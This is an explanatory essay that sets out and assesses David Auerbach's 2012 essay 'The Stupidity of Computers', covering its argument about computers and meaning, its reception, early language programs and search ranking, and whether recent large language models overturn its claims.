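# David Auerbach's essay "The Stupidity of Computers" (2012)

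## What does the essay argue, and who took notice of it?

David Auerbach's essay "The Stupidity of Computers" appeared in issue 13 of *n+1*, a New York magazine of literature, politics and culture, in winter 2012, about ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Auerbach argues that computers cannot understand what people mean, and that useful software gets round this either by counting and matching things without regard to meaning or by using categories that people drew up beforehand. He thinks computers cannot adapt to the way people describe the world, so he expects people to adapt to the computers' way, first when they fill in a profile and eventually when they think about who they are.

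Auerbach has worked as a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, according to The New Centre, an online school. His list of works, *Publications*, includes a weekly column he wrote for the online magazine Slate from 2013 to 2016. It also includes the books *Bitwise: A Life in Code* (2018), which shares the column's title, and *Meganets* (2023).

### From a third of the text to the whole

At first *n+1* put only about a third of the essay online, as Auerbach told his blog's readers in a post titled *New Articles on Computers and Culture*. The post probably dates from February or early March 2012, because it also announces an essay of his from 9 February, and he replied to a comment on it on 6 March. The free third covered what computers do easily and what they can hardly do at all. Readers without the print magazine therefore saw a piece about the limits of artificial intelligence and missed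 the argument about the self, which later drew much of the commentary.

The full essay was probably free to read online by July 2012. Auerbach's list of his writings dates it 5 July, months after the winter issue, most likely because the full version went up that day, though he does not say so. Longform, a site that recommends long magazine pieces, listed it that month as a thirty-minute read, which suggests the full text was available rather than only a third of it.

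### The vocabulary

*Semantic analysis* means processing a sentence by working out what it means. If a customer in a garden centre asks whether the mint will survive on a north-facing sill, the shop assistant understands that the customer is thinking of a pot plant in a rather dark kitchen, and has perhaps had herbs die before. A *non-semantic method* uses word counts, links or other patterns to get a useful result without working out the meaning. A search engine can find "mint" and "sill" together on a popular gardening page and return that page without representing anything about plants or light.

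A *taxonomy* is a hierarchy of categories, such as an online shop's menu, where Kitchen leads to Cookware and then to Frying Pans. In computing, an *ontology* is a formal model of some part of the world, including its categories, their properties and the relations between them. In philosophy, the word means the study of what exists. The shop's ontology would include the menu and add that a pan has a diameter and a price, that a particular lid fits a particular pan, and that a customer can buy, review or return a pan.

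Auerbach defines an ontology as "a model of reality that is amenable to logical representation". This wording comes from Jay Stanley's *Will We Mold Ourselves To Match Our Data?* (2012), a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that quotes the essay at length. For a programmer, the important part is "amenable to logical representation". A simple program can list every pan under 24 centimetres that costs less than twenty pounds, because somebody has already typed in the diameters and prices, but it can't work out which pan would suit a nervous cook in a first flat.

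### The argument, step by step

Auerbach wrote a magazine essay and did not number his premises. Put in order, they run like this.

1. Understanding ordinary language takes knowledge of the world. Sentences are full of ambiguities, and the words alone often do not settle which reading the speaker intended. A dinner guest who asks whether you can reach the salt wants the salt, and it takes some acquaintance with dinners to hear the request. As Stanley reports the point, even the basic meaning of a statement is out of reach without a grasp of how the world works.

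2. Computers lack this knowledge, however much data they hold. Auerbach opens with machines that are champions at chess and cannot follow a simple English conversation, and with IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, which answered "Kosher" to a clue about what grasshoppers eat. He had not changed his mind two years later. His essay *The Quick Time Event*, which The White Review's *David Auerbach* page dates to May 2014, begins by calling computers' ability to understand the world semantically "next to nonexistent".

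3. Useful systems therefore skip meaning, or else have people supply it in structured form. Google skipped it when it ranked web pages by the links between them. Yahoo had people supply it, in a directory of websites that they sorted by hand.

4. Structured forms spread because they are convenient. People who join Facebook enter their employer, school, location and relationship status in the fields provided, and dating sites ask for something similar. Auerbach expects the convenience of keeping more of life online to "increase the hold that formal ontologies have on us". Governments, corporations and ordinary users will all build these models, he writes, but "in unequal measure", and he foresees fights over them that will dwarf the one over school test scores.

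5. People come to see themselves through the categories, and "willingly try to conform to them". Auerbach calls the result a *flattening of the self*. On his telling, the self had been expanding for several centuries, until people in the twentieth century saw themselves as having no fixed inner nature at all. Now they will think of themselves as instances of standard types. He adds that they will embody these types "contingently but definitively", which seems to mean that a person could have landed in other boxes but regards the boxes as settling what he or she is.

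6. "Their dumbness will become ours." People will arrange their social lives, and their picture of themselves, in whatever way a computer can process. Auerbach's word for the adjustment is *accommodation*.

The essay's argument combines different kinds of claims. The claim that language requires knowledge of the world is about language. The claim that computers lack this knowledge is about machines, and a better machine could overturn it. The flattening of the self is a forecast about people. Auerbach argues that people must adjust because computers cannot "come to us and meet us in our world". If a computer did learn to handle ordinary speech, his reason for the forecast would no longer hold, though the forecast might still come true for another reason. An advertiser, for instance, may want its customers in tidy categories no matter how much language software can handle.

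The argument also has a gap between its third and fourth steps. If software can do without meaning, as Google's ranking did, then people don't have to describe themselves in a fixed vocabulary to use it. The pressure to conform comes from systems that need people to fill in the categories, and it isn't obvious that those systems should prevail. Auerbach's answer, as far as the quoted passages show, is that the categories spread beyond the systems that use them. Search engines crawl Wikipedia and Amazon, Facebook tries to infer descriptive data, and a label that somebody chose in a hurry turns up all over the web, together with what he calls "ad hoc biases and received ideas". This is a good answer for 2012, because a search engine that ignores meaning still runs over pages that people have sorted and tagged, so the ontologies reach even users who never fill in a form.

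Auerbach also explains why people would fail to notice, in a passage that the technology critic Nicholas Carr picked out in *I'm with stupid*, a post on his blog Rough Type. Auerbach thought that the web *reified* official classification schemes, though many people at the time hoped it would free information from them. That is, it led people to treat categories of their own making as features of reality. Computers "do not invent new categories", he writes. They process more and more information with the old ones, and the quantity makes it easy to forget that somebody made the categories up.

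Auerbach discussed what people should do about it under his own blog post. A programmer who had read the full essay asked whether programmers ought to give up the pleasure of writing elegant code, given the violence it does to the world it abstracts from. Auerbach replied on 6 March 2012 that code has morally defensible uses, but that the larger movement towards classification "cannot be turned back". He thought the responsibility now is to make it as evident as possible that the classifications could have been different, and added that people had needed this before computers existed. This position is milder than "their dumbness will become ours" suggests, since it leaves room for people to use the categories and still recognise that they could have been different.

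### Readers

Most of the traceable response came from blogs and forums. Carr endorsed the essay without reservation in an undated post. He calls the digital computer the greatest of tricksters because it deceives people about the nature of their own thought, and he credits Auerbach with describing both the trick and people's complicity in it. The post closes with the idea that if a machine ever passes the Turing test, it will probably mean that people have forgotten what it is to be human. A machine passes the test if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. This idea makes the thesis very hard to test, because a machine's success would count as further evidence of human decline.

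Under the same post, a reader named Tom Lord left a comment several times as long as the post. Lord thought that Auerbach had a confused theory of meaning and that his point about people measuring themselves against imposed categories was not new. He got angrier as he went, and by the passage on the flattening of the self he was asking what the sentence even meant. He still thought the subject deserved a better treatment than Auerbach had given it. He wrote that computers help to classify people, that this matters to political power, and that people do learn to see themselves through the classifications.

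Stanley wrote about the essay from a privacy perspective in a commentary dated 19 July 2012. He called the analysis "fascinating, insightful, and persuasive" and the thesis fresh, though he thought the title a truism. His reservations were that bureaucracies were putting people into defined categories long before computers, and that computers might adapt to people more than Auerbach allowed.

The largest discussion took place on Hacker News, a forum where programmers post links and vote on them. The user mgunes (2014) posted the essay there on 7 February 2014, in a thread called *The Stupidity of Computers*, which drew 181 points and 94 comments. Many commenters liked it a great deal. One had never heard of *n+1* and was "deeply impressed", and another had not seen reporting of this quality even in the technology press. A few found the essay too long.

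One commenter objected that the essay's argument was only that computers cannot do something yet and so never will. This is unfair to the later part of the essay, but it identifies a weakness, because the forecast about people depends on computers never gaining the ability, or at least not for a very long time. Another objected that categories were becoming less rigid. British education used to offer one official sequence of exams and degrees, but with online courses and Wikipedia, learners could now choose among many competing schemes. An autistic commenter rejected the premise that stupidity is a defect, saying that after a day of people guessing at one another's intentions, it was a relief to deal with a machine that took commands literally, including typos.

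Several Amazon customers complained that its recommendations were bad. One who had long bought science fiction bought one book on web design and one on investing, and then got recommendations only for web design and Warren Buffett. If that was typical, Amazon's model of its customers was too crude for anyone to mistake it for their own description of themselves. But one commenter was surprised by how accurate the recommendations were, at least for video, and these anecdotes are too few to show which experience was typical.

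The most technical exchange concerned NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that reads the web and builds an ontology from a small set of starting facts, largely without supervision. A commenter put its accuracy at 87 per cent and predicted that articles like Auerbach's would be out of date fairly soon. If a program can build its own ontology, it is no longer quite true that computers only reuse the categories people give them. Someone else replied with an example of NELL's errors. It had classed internet cookies as baked goods. It then found the phrases "I deleted my Internet cookies" and "I deleted my files" and, because they were similar, classed computer files as baked goods too.

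## Why did Auerbach think computers could not understand language?

Auerbach relied on evidence like NELL's mistake about cookies. His case is mostly a history of programs, from the 1960s to 2011, that appeared to understand English until someone typed something their makers had not prepared for.

### Programs that talked

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitates a psychotherapist. ELIZA scans the user's sentence for a keyword. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into pieces and rules that build a reply from those pieces, changing "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". If a user types "I am worried about my gerbil", the template for "I am" keeps the rest of the sentence, and ELIZA can reply "How long have you been worried about your gerbil?" The same rule applies to "I am a gerbil", so ELIZA could reply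 "How long have you been a gerbil?"

In the conversation reprinted in Lapham's Quarterly's *Talking Cure*, a woman says that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA repeats her sentence with the pronouns changed. When she mentions her mother, ELIZA asks her to say more about her family, because the script links the two words. If the program finds no keyword, it uses a set phrase such as "Please go on", as Delaney Hall explained on the design podcast 99% Invisible. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on the program, *ELIZA*, treats the script as data, so a programmer could replace the therapist with another character without changing the rest of the program. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world and still keep a conversation going.

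MGonz also left the understanding to the human, and hid this by being rude. Mark Humphrys, then a student at University College Dublin, put it online in 1989, and a stranger in Iowa argued with it for about an hour and a half. Its stock replies were mostly insults and crude questions. An insult hardly has to connect with what the other person just said, so the program could lose track of the conversation without revealing that it was a program.

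SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT a few years after ELIZA, is a much better program. It simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and the user typed orders and questions about them. Auerbach prints its analysis of an order to pick up a big red block. The analysis marks the sentence as a command, attaches "up" to "pick", and marks "a big red block" as an indefinite object, so any big red block will do. Nearly all of this is grammar. The meaning is in two structures, labelled RSS1 and OSS4, that the program built separately for the action and the object. It used these to assemble instructions to find something on the table that is a block, is red and is big, clear anything off it, and lift it.

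SHRDLU could even use its knowledge of the table to settle an ambiguity. In "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box," either the pyramid is already on the block or the block is already in the box, and SHRDLU could check which was true. This is semantic analysis by any reasonable standard, so SHRDLU is evidence against the claim that computers can't process meaning at all. It supports the narrower claim that computers can't process meaning without the relevant knowledge of the world. Winograd could supply that knowledge because SHRDLU's whole world was a table of blocks, but nobody knew how to write out the rest of the world in the same way.

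Ask Jeeves, a search site of the late 1990s, invited people to type questions the way they would ask a person. According to *Thoughts on The Stupidity of Computers*, a reader's summary of the essay, it recognised only patterns that somebody had coded by hand. A pattern such as "How old is ...?" matches one way of asking a person's age, but "When was ... born?" needs a separate pattern. Names cause the same problem. Big Think, a website that summarises articles from elsewhere, cites Auerbach's example that Ask Jeeves could not tell that President Clinton was Bill Clinton. It also repeats the judgement that Ask Jeeves barely improved on ELIZA's technology from 1966.

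A commenter in the thread that mgunes started was surprised that Auerbach had left out Wolfram Alpha, a question-answering site, and linked to a query there about the president's age. This is a fair complaint about the essay's coverage, but Wolfram Alpha draws on data that its staff collected and organized, so its success would fit Auerbach's view that software does well where people have supplied the meaning beforehand.

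IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, came closest to handling open-ended English. It broke a clue into parts, searched a very large store of text for possible answers, ran hundreds of tests on each candidate, and combined the results into a confidence level that determined whether it would buzz. For the clue "What grasshoppers eat", it answered "Kosher", probably because Jewish dietary law allows people to eat certain locusts, so texts containing "grasshoppers" and "eat" often contain "kosher" too. Those texts don't answer the clue, because they are about people eating grasshoppers.

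One commenter in the same thread asked whether grasshoppers eat anything that isn't kosher. Others looked it up and found that some grasshoppers are omnivores, so they presumably do.

Auerbach chose Watson's answer "kosher" because it is funny, so it is very little evidence of how accurate the winning machine was. It is better evidence of how the machine worked. Another commenter, writing about NELL, pointed out that nobody thinks much less of a person who can't place a small African country on the map, but they would if the person placed it on Mars. "Kosher" is the second kind of mistake, because it isn't a kind of food. A player who understood the clue but didn't know the answer would have guessed leaves. Someone else replied that a small child would make exactly the cookie mistake, which is a reasonable point, though small children usually grow out of such mistakes.

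### Search without meaning

Search engines used a simpler method that did not require understanding language. *Chapter 2*, a Kansas State University course text, describes how AltaVista, a leading search engine of the late 1990s, downloaded every page it could find and saved the words in an enormous table. Such a table shows which pages contain the word "hermeneutics" (the theory of interpreting texts), but not which of them are about hermeneutics.

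Auerbach comes at this through a small exercise. Suppose a computer has to find the most common word on a page, as a hint to the page's subject. The programmer must spell out every step of the count, and at the end of it the answer is probably "the". The interesting words, he writes, are "words like myxomatosis or hermeneutics", and more exactly the words that are uncommon in general and turn up unusually often on this page. Karen Spärck Jones, a British computer scientist, proposed weighting words by their rarity in 1972. A standard version of the score is:

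score = count on the page × log₁₀(all pages ÷ pages containing the word)

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 pages, "the" appears on every page and occurs 60 times on one of them. The fraction is 1,000,000/1,000,000, or 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is 60 × 0 = 0. "Hermeneutics" occurs 5 times on the same page but appears on only 100 pages in all. Its fraction is 1,000,000/100, or 10,000, the logarithm is 4, and the score is 5 × 4 = 20. The logarithm limits the effect of rarity, so a word that is ten times rarer gains one point per occurrence instead of counting ten times as much.

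The calculation doesn't represent what hermeneutics is, so a page that discusses the interpretation of scripture at length but never uses the word "hermeneutics" scores 0 for it.

One reader in the Hacker News thread asked whether Auerbach had ever tried getting a human to find the most common word on a page, a task people do badly. Another reader replied that the joke illustrated Auerbach's point, because it took a person to notice what was odd about the example and be sarcastic about it.

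Counting words does not separate a good page on hermeneutics from a bad one. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, used links for that. Stanley calls their algorithm "PageView", a slip for PageRank. Each page gets a score, and it shares that score out equally among the pages it links to:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over every page q that links to p

Here N is the number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. If a person follows a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page, PR(p) is the share of time they spend on page p in the long run.

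For a web of three pages, let A link to B and C, B link to C, and C link to A. Each page receives 0.15/3 = 0.05 to begin with. The rest comes from links:

- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

The solution is A ≈ 0.388, B ≈ 0.215 and C ≈ 0.397. The real web has far too many equations to solve by hand, so the computer starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing. C scores highest because both of the other pages link to it. A and B have one incoming link each, but A's comes from C, which links only to A and so doesn't split its score. A therefore scores almost as high as C and far higher than B.

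So Google could rank a page on grasshoppers without any representation of a grasshopper. *Blog 1* (2014), another reader's summary, concludes that Google made searching better without learning English. But the ranking still relied on human understanding. Somebody read page C, thought it worth a visit and linked to it. PageRank adds up a very large number of such decisions, and it works to the extent that the people who made them understood what they were reading.

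### "I will go to the store if you do"

Auerbach also makes a more direct argument, which Tom Lord quoted in his long comment under *I'm with stupid*. Auerbach says that "I will go to the store if you do" is unambiguous to an English speaker. He takes it to mean that the speaker will go only if the other person comes along on the same trip. To analyse the sentence, a program must determine what "state of affairs" it represents in the world.

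A good deal happens between the sentence and the paraphrase. The hearer has to work out that "do" stands for "go to the store", that the two people will go together, and that "if" means something like "only if". The last of these is the most interesting, because in strict logic "if" and "only if" make different claims:

| What happens | "I will go if you do" | "I will go only if you do" | What a hearer usually concludes |
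| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both go | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| You go, I stay | ruled out | allowed | ruled out |
| I go, you stay | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
| Both stay | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The table also shows a small problem with Auerbach's paraphrase. Read as literally as a computer would read it, the paraphrase leaves out the promise, because a person who will go *only if* you go has not said that they will go if you do. The hearer normally concludes "if and only if", which Auerbach no doubt meant and relied on his readers to see.

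The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described the step in *On Invited Inferences* (1971). A promise of five dollars if you mow the lawn invites the conclusion that you get nothing if you don't, although the words leave that open. Whether people draw such a conclusion depends on the circumstances. "There is milk in the fridge if you want some" has the same "if", but nobody concludes that there is no milk if they don't want any. A program that always read "if" as "only if", or never did, would misread one of these sentences.

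Lord first objects that the store sentence is ambiguous on its own, and that Auerbach himself goes on to list other meanings. Lord is right. Suppose a woman tells her brother that she is going to the store to complain to his manager, and he answers, "I will go to the store if you do." His answer is closer to a threat than an offer of company, and they needn't share a car. But I don't think this damages Auerbach's argument. If the words alone don't fix the meaning, hearers must get the rest from somewhere else, most obviously from what they know about shops, siblings and managers. Auerbach would have done better to say that the sentence is ambiguous and that people rarely notice.

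Computers' weakness here was common knowledge in 2012. *New math model can help computers avoid communication breakdowns* (2012), a news report from that May, says that computers are not very good at *pragmatics*, the use of language in social situations, and gives the example of a shop sign that reads "Baby sale". It describes a first attempt at a remedy by two Stanford psychologists, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. Their model assumes that speakers prefer words that fit fewer of the objects in view. For example, a speaker who can see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square says only "blue". A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits one object, so the model gives them a 1 in 3 chance of saying "blue". A speaker who meant the blue square could say "blue" or "square", which fit two objects each, so the chance is 1 in 2. If both blue objects were equally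 likely beforehand, there is now a 60 per cent chance that the speaker meant the square.

A computer can therefore calculate at least one inference from what a speaker chose not to say. But the researcher had to list the objects and the words first, so the model is limited in much the same way as SHRDLU was with its table.

Lord also makes a more basic complaint, asking what sort of thing "the meaning" is supposed to be. Auerbach gives another sentence as the meaning in one place and a state of affairs in another. If a sentence means a second sentence, Lord asks, does the second one mean itself, or is there a third "waiting in the wings"? He prefers the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared speaking to playing games and looked for the meaning of words in what people do with them. On this view, Lord argues, ELIZA, Ask Jeeves, MGonz and Google each implement a primitive language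 perfectly. Google's query language, he says, is "(by definition) perfectly understood" by the machines that process it. People understand it too, since they email queries to each other and can read a server log to see what brought visitors to a site.

The point about the two accounts of meaning is fair to Auerbach's wording, but his argument needs neither account. Someone who understands the store sentence can fetch a coat, say no, suggest tomorrow, or point out that the store closed an hour ago. These responses are all part of using language, and the programs of 2012 could not manage them. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. SHRDLU could more or less play this language game, but it could not take part in most others.

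Lord's argument goes wrong in claiming that a query means, by definition, whatever Google does with it. If that were true, Google could never misunderstand a query, and neither could Ask Jeeves when it lost track of President Clinton. Yet people get bad results and rephrase their queries, and engineers judge some results to be failures and change the software. There must be some standard for a right answer besides the program's own behaviour. Wittgenstein gives Lord little support here, because he argued that if whatever seems right to me is right, then there is no such thing as being right.

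Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, offers a more useful test: a listener has understood if they respond appropriately for the situation. For example, a woman says that she needs the first train to Nashville. A timetable program that gives her the departure time and track has understood her completely, but her boyfriend, who knows that her mother is in hospital there, has not understood her at all if he gives the same answer.

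By this test, Lord is right that a program can understand everything its job requires. Google's keyword search came fairly close to that, but Ask Jeeves did not, because it had invited people to talk to it as they would to a person. Auerbach's claim is then limited to conversation, but that is most of what he needs to support his forecast. The forecast is about software that has to deal with people's lives in their own terms, which a timetable program does not have to do.

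### Not yet, or never?

The Hacker News commenter who accused Auerbach of arguing from "not yet" to "never" would have a strong objection if Auerbach had claimed "never", but he does not seem to have done so. *"The Stupidity of Computers" Blog and Review* (2014), a reader's summary with page references, quotes him as saying that computers will not "acquire minds anytime soon", and that artificial intelligence might under some condition become "remotely plausible". *Blog 1* also takes him to be describing the limit "at this moment in time". Some of his phrasing does suggest a permanent limit, such as "Computers cannot come to us", from the end of the essay, which sets no time limit.

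Auerbach names two pathways for the future. Stanley quotes the one most readers discussed, "We will bring ourselves to computers". The same 2014 review quotes the other, "we will bring computers to us, not semantically but physically". The words "not semantically" mean that computers will get closer to us without understanding us. A phone in every pocket is near its owner all day and can collect more data, but it still can't follow what the owner means. The review reads the passage in roughly this way, and gives electronic learning in Taiwan as an example of the spread of computers. If this reading is correct, computers don't learn to understand people on either pathway, so people have to adjust to computers.

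I find it puzzling that the review suggests meaning would have to become less important before artificial intelligence could be plausible. My guess is that Auerbach was thinking of the physical pathway, in which a machine that moves about among people might pick up the knowledge of the world that a machine with only text lacks. This would fit his premise that language depends on such knowledge.

It would also fit what he wrote later. In a passage from *Bitwise* (2018), reproduced by the art and theory platform e-flux, he watches his infant daughter learn. He writes that children's move from free association to rational explanation is a mystery that artificial intelligence "has yet to conquer". He expects that if people did build a general learning network, they could watch it grow up but could no more debug it than they can debug a child. The passage can't prove what he believed in 2012,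 but it suggests that he didn't think such a network was impossible.

Showing that computers could never understand language would have required a different argument. One commenter in the thread said that there are absolute limits on what transistors and logic gates can do, and others brought up the theory of computation, which does contain such limits. For instance, no program can correctly answer every question about what other programs will do. But nobody has shown that a person can either, and people still hold conversations, so this limit doesn't show that computers can't.

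Auerbach describes about 45 years in which clever people tried and failed to get computers to understand English. That is decent evidence that computers would not understand it soon, provided that the next attempts resemble the old ones. A commenter in the thread gave two reasons to think they might not, one of which was hardware. The commenter estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 active connections and about 100 cycles a second), some 10,000 times the power of the commenter's desktop computer. The estimate is crude, and another reader replied that transistors are far faster than neurons and that the comparison is not straightforward. But if a shortage of computing power was part of the problem, that part would shrink every year.

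The other reason, which seems to me more serious, was that programmers were increasingly writing learning algorithms and letting the computer work out what to do. ELIZA, SHRDLU and Ask Jeeves all struggled because somebody had to write their rules by hand, and there were always more rules to write. Their failures are weak evidence about a program that learns its rules from examples. Of the systems whose handling of ordinary English Auerbach discussed, only Watson learned to any great extent, and it won its quiz despite answering "Kosher". IBM had used old quiz questions to train it to weigh its evidence.

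## Have large language models refuted the claim that computers cannot understand?

In the essay's opening, as quoted on his blog, Auerbach writes that machines "can't understand a simple English conversation". This is now false as a claim about performance. It could also be a claim about what goes on inside a machine that converses well. That claim is still disputed, and Auerbach was defending it by 2023.

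### Learning from the next word

A large language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives the short account of how it learns: it picks up the statistical patterns of language in order to predict the next word. In more detail, the computer takes a passage from a huge collection of text, hides what comes next, and has the model give a probability to every word that might follow. (Strictly these are *tokens*, which can be pieces of words.) It then works out a penalty:

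penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

Suppose the passage runs "Nobody watered the mint, and by Friday it had" and the next word is "wilted". The penalty is 3.9 if the model gave "wilted" a probability of 0.02, and 1.6 if it gave 0.2. The computer slightly adjusts all the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then repeats the process over trillions of words of text.

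A model can lower its penalty a little by learning that "had" often comes before a past participle. To lower it much further, it has to learn something about mint, water and the passage of four or five days without anyone typing in these facts.

People do step in afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) describes this for LaMDA, a Google chatbot. Raters labelled a few thousand sample replies as sensible or not, and specific or not. When asked for its favourite island, LaMDA got credit for answering "Hawaii" but not for "I don't know", which is sensible but not specific. LaMDA had never been to an island, and Agüera y Arcas cheerfully calls its answer bullshitting. Developers of newer models also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and these models often write out long working before they reply.

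The essay allowed for software that skips meaning, like Google's link ranking, and software that has people encode meaning, like Yahoo's directory. A language model trained to predict text fits neither description. Nobody writes its rules, but it can't predict well while ignoring meaning, because what people write next depends on what they mean. It still depends on human understanding, as PageRank did, since people wrote the text it learns from. Auerbach used Watson's answer "Kosher" to show that a machine could hold an enormous amount of text and know very little. He was right about Watson, which mostly searched its text for candidate answers, but predicting how text continues turned out to be a much better way to learn from it.

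### A simple English conversation

Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, devised the best-known test of Auerbach's premise that understanding language requires knowledge of the world. In his example, councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes whom "they" refers to, and a reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and demonstrations to tell which group is meant.

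In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs to test machine understanding. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped build the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each question used one sentence from a pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right only half the time. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that could be solved by word association. A sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be unsuitable, because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

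At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than guessing. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent.

Kocijan and colleagues did not think the machines had acquired common sense. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one puzzle without making progress on understanding. The systems that picked the right noun were also poor at picking the right explanation for their choice. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to assume that resolving a pronoun requires common sense.

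That conclusion is also a problem for Auerbach, because it means one of the first two steps of his argument must be wrong. If programs with no knowledge of the world can work out who feared violence, then ordinary English takes less knowledge than he thought. If the programs do have the knowledge, they got it from text, and he was wrong that more data wouldn't supply it.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested models on conversation rather than pronoun puzzles, in a study they released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The judges and human partners were 126 students and 158 people from an online panel. The researchers instructed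 some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang.

| System | Length of chat | How often judges picked it as the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5, with the persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
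| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The fifteen-minute results come from a repeat with 205 new participants, which Dolan reports.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the human nearly three times out of four. But they also picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that used keyword templates, slightly more often than GPT-4o, which could summarise a contract or fix a program, so the test can't be measuring command of English alone. Judges took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, and Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Nicholas Carr had predicted that when a machine passed, it would mean that people had forgotten what it is to be human. A more ordinary explanation is that judges had only five minutes to get to know a stranger, and that everyone makes typing errors. The students did slightly better than the online panel, possibly because they could ask about the campus.

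Still, a 15-minute chat with a suspicious judge is a simple English conversation by ordinary standards, and GPT-5 handled one competently.

Ambiguous sentences give models more trouble. *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023; revised in 2025 to include OpenAI's o1) tested four models on thirty newly written sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out". Either Eliza wants a woman expelled, or the sentence is about a plaster cast. All four models said this sentence was ambiguous, but that is weak evidence that they recognised the ambiguity, because every sentence in the set was ambiguous and some models tend to say yes. The models also had to diagram the grammatical structure of each reading, which was harder. For this sentence, only o1 did so correctly, and it gave a correct explanation in plain English. GPT-4's diagrams were too muddled to interpret.

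Models are worse at noticing an ambiguity for themselves. *Trick or Neat* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers struggled to identify ambiguous sentences. Yet a simple classifier could reliably tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones by reading the numbers inside the models, so those numbers contained information that the models' answers didn't use. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) points to one possible reason. It uses 5,712 Chinese sentences, 2,414 of them ambiguous, and finds that models are less certain about the ambiguous ones, as they should be. But the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions reduces this uncertainty and makes the model overconfident.

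*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) says that, in everyday use, models often answer one reading of a request without mentioning that there was another. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) is more favourable, describing the leading models as apparently handling many ambiguities well, but it also finds that models get worse at producing ambiguous expressions as the ambiguity increases.

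Settling on one reading of an ambiguous sentence and carrying on is a fault in an assistant, but Auerbach did the same with the sentence about going to the store, which he called unambiguous.

By late 2026 developers had moved on to much harder tests than conversation. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test and reported a best score of 2.5 per cent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. A client's brief is ordinary writing, and it leaves out whatever the client thought too obvious to mention. An agent can hardly produce professional work from a brief it couldn't follow, though its failures are weak evidence about language, because it may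 follow a brief perfectly and then draw a bad logo. Computers can now take part in simple English conversations, and in a good many complicated ones, so the essay's claim about performance is false.

### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however well it performs. They define *form* as the marks or sounds of a language, and *meaning* as the link between form and what a speaker wants to convey, which is usually about something other than language.

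In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands write to each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is superb at statistics and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Small talk goes well. When the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with the kind of praise such messages usually get. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has a few sticks and asks urgently how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller argue that the small talk worked only because the islander read a meaning into the replies.

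Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same idea to current chatbots, writing that at a fundamental level they are "only manipulating linguistic form". A reader makes sense of words by considering what the writer knows, what the two of them have in common, and what the writer must have been trying to convey. That means imagining a mind behind the text, which people do by reflex even when a machine wrote it. Weizenbaum saw this when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private.

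Agüera y Arcas takes the opposite view, that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke, and asked what broke. LaMDA answered that the bottle did. When he changed the story to a violin dropped on the bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin broke. He says no web page had described these accidents, so LaMDA wasn't repeating one. If nobody can say how to tell real understanding from fake, he would drop the idea of fake understanding, though a philosopher may call LaMDA's answers mere symbol manipulation.

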